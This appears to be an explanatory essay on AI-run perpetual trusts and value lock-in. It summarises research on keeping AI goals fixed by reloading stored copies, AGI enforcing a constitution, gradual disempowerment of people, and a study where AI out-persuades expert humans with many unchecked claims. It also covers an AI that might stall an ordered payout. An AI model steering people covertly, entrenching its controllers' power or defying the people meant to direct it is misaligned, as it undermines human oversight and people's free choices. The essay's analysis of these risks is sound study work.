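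The stored mind must not change by accident. Computers can prevent this by keeping several copies of each piece of data and using the version that most copies share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, independently of the others. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and with five, about once in 100,000. If the copies are on different continents, no single fire or earthquake can destroy them all.

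An AI manager has to learn, and learning might change its goals. One proposal is to let the working systems learn while keeping an unchanged copy of the original. When a hard question came up, the institution would start the original afresh, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask it to decide. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and have them compare their answers, in case the order of the arguments had affected the result.

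Other AI systems would then hold the workers to that ruling. They could often reset routine workers to a tested state, test others in simulated crises, and check the work of those that had learned a great deal. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from hearing it. In the extreme case it could halt progress in philosophy altogether, so values that made no sense on reflection might last, even in a trust set up to wait for people to reflect.

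Past institutions had no such methods. The paper attributes their instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies, and rebellion from within. The evidence on how much leaders' ageing and death matter is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Anders Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Endowments often changed because somebody new interpreted them. Victorian officials decided that a gift to the poor of Kensington could pay for evening classes, and Ottoman judges approved leases that gave away most of a property's value. If they had been required to ask the founder's stored mind, they would have had much less freedom to make such changes, for good purposes or bad.

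An AI that knew a donor's mind could sometimes be more flexible than a deed, though. The courts had to guess what Gaspard Farrer would have wanted for the National Fund, and they kept close to a purpose that had become hopeless. An AI that knew him well might have said in 1950 that he never meant anyone to wait another 600 years, and recommended a new use he would have liked. But that use would still have reflected the preferences of a banker born in the nineteenth century. Such an AI could help the trust adapt its methods without making it any more able to change its values.

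Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that this is feasible, not that it is likely. They are confident that information can be stored, but less sure that designers can align AI or rule out every cause of changing goals. The plan also depends on a dominant institution with no military or economic rival, which could ban unaligned AI and use slow, expensive methods to check its own. The example trust has to compete with other investors, so it couldn't afford such thorough testing, and a government could seize its assets. But it would need to keep its instructions fixed for only 30 years to defeat the assembly.

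### How much this century may settle

MacAskill builds on that argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant country, company or alliance that wants to fix a constitution forever. It aligns an AGI with the constitution and gives it the power to enforce the rules, perhaps by making all police and military robots obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places and, as other AI systems learn and change, reloads the original to check that they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

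A single country could do this within its borders, and two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty if each could verify what the other's systems were built to do. A trust has no police, but an AI that controls its accounts could enforce the trust deed by declining to make payments the deed forbids.

MacAskill also expects longer lives to remove a limit on entrenched power. Trustees who didn't age could stay on the board for centuries, and if they could design the AI systems or people who replaced them, even their retirement wouldn't change much. The fixed nine-year terms that founders might write into a deed would then matter much more than they do now.

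MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose there are only two possible futures, one worth 100 and one worth 0, each with a 50% chance. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 100², or 2,500. To cut it by a third, events this century would have to move the chance of the good future from 50% to about 79% or about 21%. MacAskill attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI taking power from people, so institutions and the concentration of power among people could account for some of it.

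This is his own judgement, and he isn't confident that the events behind it will happen. It also concerns civilisation as a whole, so it doesn't show how much one trust would settle. But it suggests that the assembly could meet too late. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, Forethought's summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. In such an explosion, AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If one does start by then, an assembly that met in year 30 might find that other people had already settled many of the questions it cared about, even if its own money was untouched. Lock-in escape velocity could make their answers very hard to reverse.

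A reader of the summary objects that several long-lived AI institutions with conflicting values might compete, and that natural selection would keep changing which values had influence. Dividing the money among ten trusts might have a similar effect on a small scale. One set of instructions would be less likely to govern everything, but competition could also favour whichever trust was best at growing, as Christiano feared for institutions with easily measured goals.

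### Institutions that no longer need people

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that institutions may, without anyone planning it, stop serving people whose work they no longer need. Those people would lose both their wages and the power to strike. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, and drafts the laws that officials pass, people may find it harder to notice the problem or organise against it.

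Replacing human staff with AI might also remove the kind of power that OpenAI's employees had over their board. Human staff at the example trust could use that power selfishly, by threatening to resign if the assembly spent the fund. But they could also use it to protect the assembly. If the trustees decided in year 20 to cancel the assembly, 500 human employees might refuse to carry out the order, leak it to a newspaper, or leave. An AI workforce aligned with the trustees would do none of these things.

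*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that wages may vanish but disputes that people would therefore lose power. Some people would still own capital, and aligned AI could invest it for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. People would also remain the main customers for culture, so ideas that were bad for them should lose out. The paper finds no clear reason why the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and countries would let themselves lose power when truthful AI could warn them. It accepts that everyone could lose power even after alignment had been solved. Its rough estimate, based on a couple of days' thought, is that this is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in a few people.

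The trust's beneficiaries should not be much reassured by this criticism. In the concentration of power that the notes predict, people who own capital, run companies or hold office keep their influence, and the trustees would be among them. The beneficiaries would lose out unless they could enforce their claim. If the trust did pay, it would help them by giving a share of the capital to people who had none. So the concentration of power makes the trust more valuable to them, but it also gives the trustees a better chance of keeping the assets.

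*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) raises a different objection. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but Jedlička thinks they leave out feedback that would slow it down. People notice what is happening to them, disagree about what it means, and organise. Technology may make a change possible, but people still decide whether to make it. Some of the earlier cases support this view. Alaska Natives changed the rule on selling their shares four years before it could hurt them. However, they had votes and a Congress that would listen, and the argument is partly about whether people would keep that kind of power.

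Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if the public came to believe in year 12 that an AI-run trust would never release its money, a government might win an election by promising to seize it. If the government then did so, the assembly would never get to decide how to use the money, which is what people had feared. Jedlička illustrates such possibilities with historical examples but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

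### What an AI adviser can do to an opinion

If the trust supplies the assembly's AI advisers, the trustees may not need to control the vote. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., June 2026, later revised) reports four experiments on how much AI can change people's minds in conversation. The experiments included 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

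In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and rated the policy again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group.

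| Human persuaders | How many | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a £1,000 prize. Afterwards, 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1.

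AI seems to win mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not they were true, and people were very bad at noticing which were false.

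In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 6.6 pence.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no detectable effect on giving after about four and a half months.

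Among people in the study who started out against a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person. If 80 of the assembly's 100 members opposed extending the trust, and each of them had one conversation with a persuasive AI, those rates would produce 58 votes for the extension. Human persuaders would produce between 39 and 47. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the assembly's members would hear from both sides, talk to each other for weeks, and know how much was at stake, while the people in the study were paid volunteers chatting with a stranger.

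The study tested AI that was told to persuade, so it doesn't show that an AI adviser would push members towards the trustees' view without being told to. But in the policy experiments, the AI was told to persuade by providing information. A member who asked for the facts might be unable to tell whether an adviser was informing or steering her, since either kind would give her a long list of relevant claims.

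Hiring a different AI might not solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides have equal access to the best systems, the companies that supply them can decide which positions their models will argue for. The example trust owns shares in those companies, which would lose money if the assembly voted for less AI. A publicly funded model would be safer, and so would two advisers from suppliers with opposing interests, each checking the other's claims.

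The results also suggest two precautions. The assembly could limit both the length and the speed of its advisers' answers, since the two limits together removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. It could also stop using AI advisers several months before the final vote. This would keep the trustees from winning by speaking last, though members would forget some true and useful things in that time.

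### When the trustees and the assembly disagree

Whether an AI manager loosens or tightens the hold depends mostly on whose instructions it follows in a dispute. Suppose an AI controls the fund's accounts, the assembly votes to release 60% of the fund, and the trustees object that the vote was invalid. The money would be released only if the AI followed the assembly's instructions over the trustees' objection.

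| Whose instructions the AI follows | What happens to the money | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The trustees' | It stays invested unless a court steps in | The trustees can ignore the assembly more efficiently than before |
| The assembly's, from the day it meets | The AI releases 60% | Whoever chooses the assembly's members controls the fund |
| The founders', as a stored AI from year 1 interprets them | It depends on what the founders let the AI judge | The founders can overrule everyone who came later |
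| A court's | It stays invested until the judgment | Years of delay, and perhaps a ruling that keeps close to the old purpose |

If the AI follows the trustees, most of the advantages of its having no career or salary disappear, because the trustees have both. The founders could make it follow the assembly instead, but they would still have to define what counts as the assembly, and trustees who couldn't overrule its vote might try to replace its members.

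The stored AI could be the best safeguard in the table or the worst, depending on what it checks. If it only checks whether the organisers chose the members by lottery and counted the votes correctly, the assembly can do almost anything with the money. If it also checks whether the decision "benefits humanity", it will judge that by what the founders thought in year 1, so the assembly can do only what they would have approved.

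Who can change the AI's instructions matters just as much. If the trust replaces its AI every two years to keep up with other investors, it will have done so about 15 times by year 30. Each time, somebody chooses the new system, tells it what the deed means, and decides which tests it has to pass. The trustees could change the trust's purpose this way without amending the deed, which is a less visible version of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion. The supplier could also change the purpose by updating the model.

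A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigibility would prevent people from gradually losing influence, though the commenter defines the word differently from Christiano. But if only the trustees can correct the trust's AI, the assembly might still get nothing.

The founders could split the job between two systems. One would invest the money and follow the trustees. The other would hold the power to release it and follow the assembly. Until the assembly met, any change to the second system would need the agreement of both the trustees and an outside body. After that, only the assembly could change it. The founders could also require a rehearsal every five years, in which a citizens' panel ordered the release of 0.1% of the fund while the trustees formally objected. The first rehearsal would release about $1 billion to whatever the panel chose. If the AI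 stalled, people would find out in year 5, with 25 years left to fix it.
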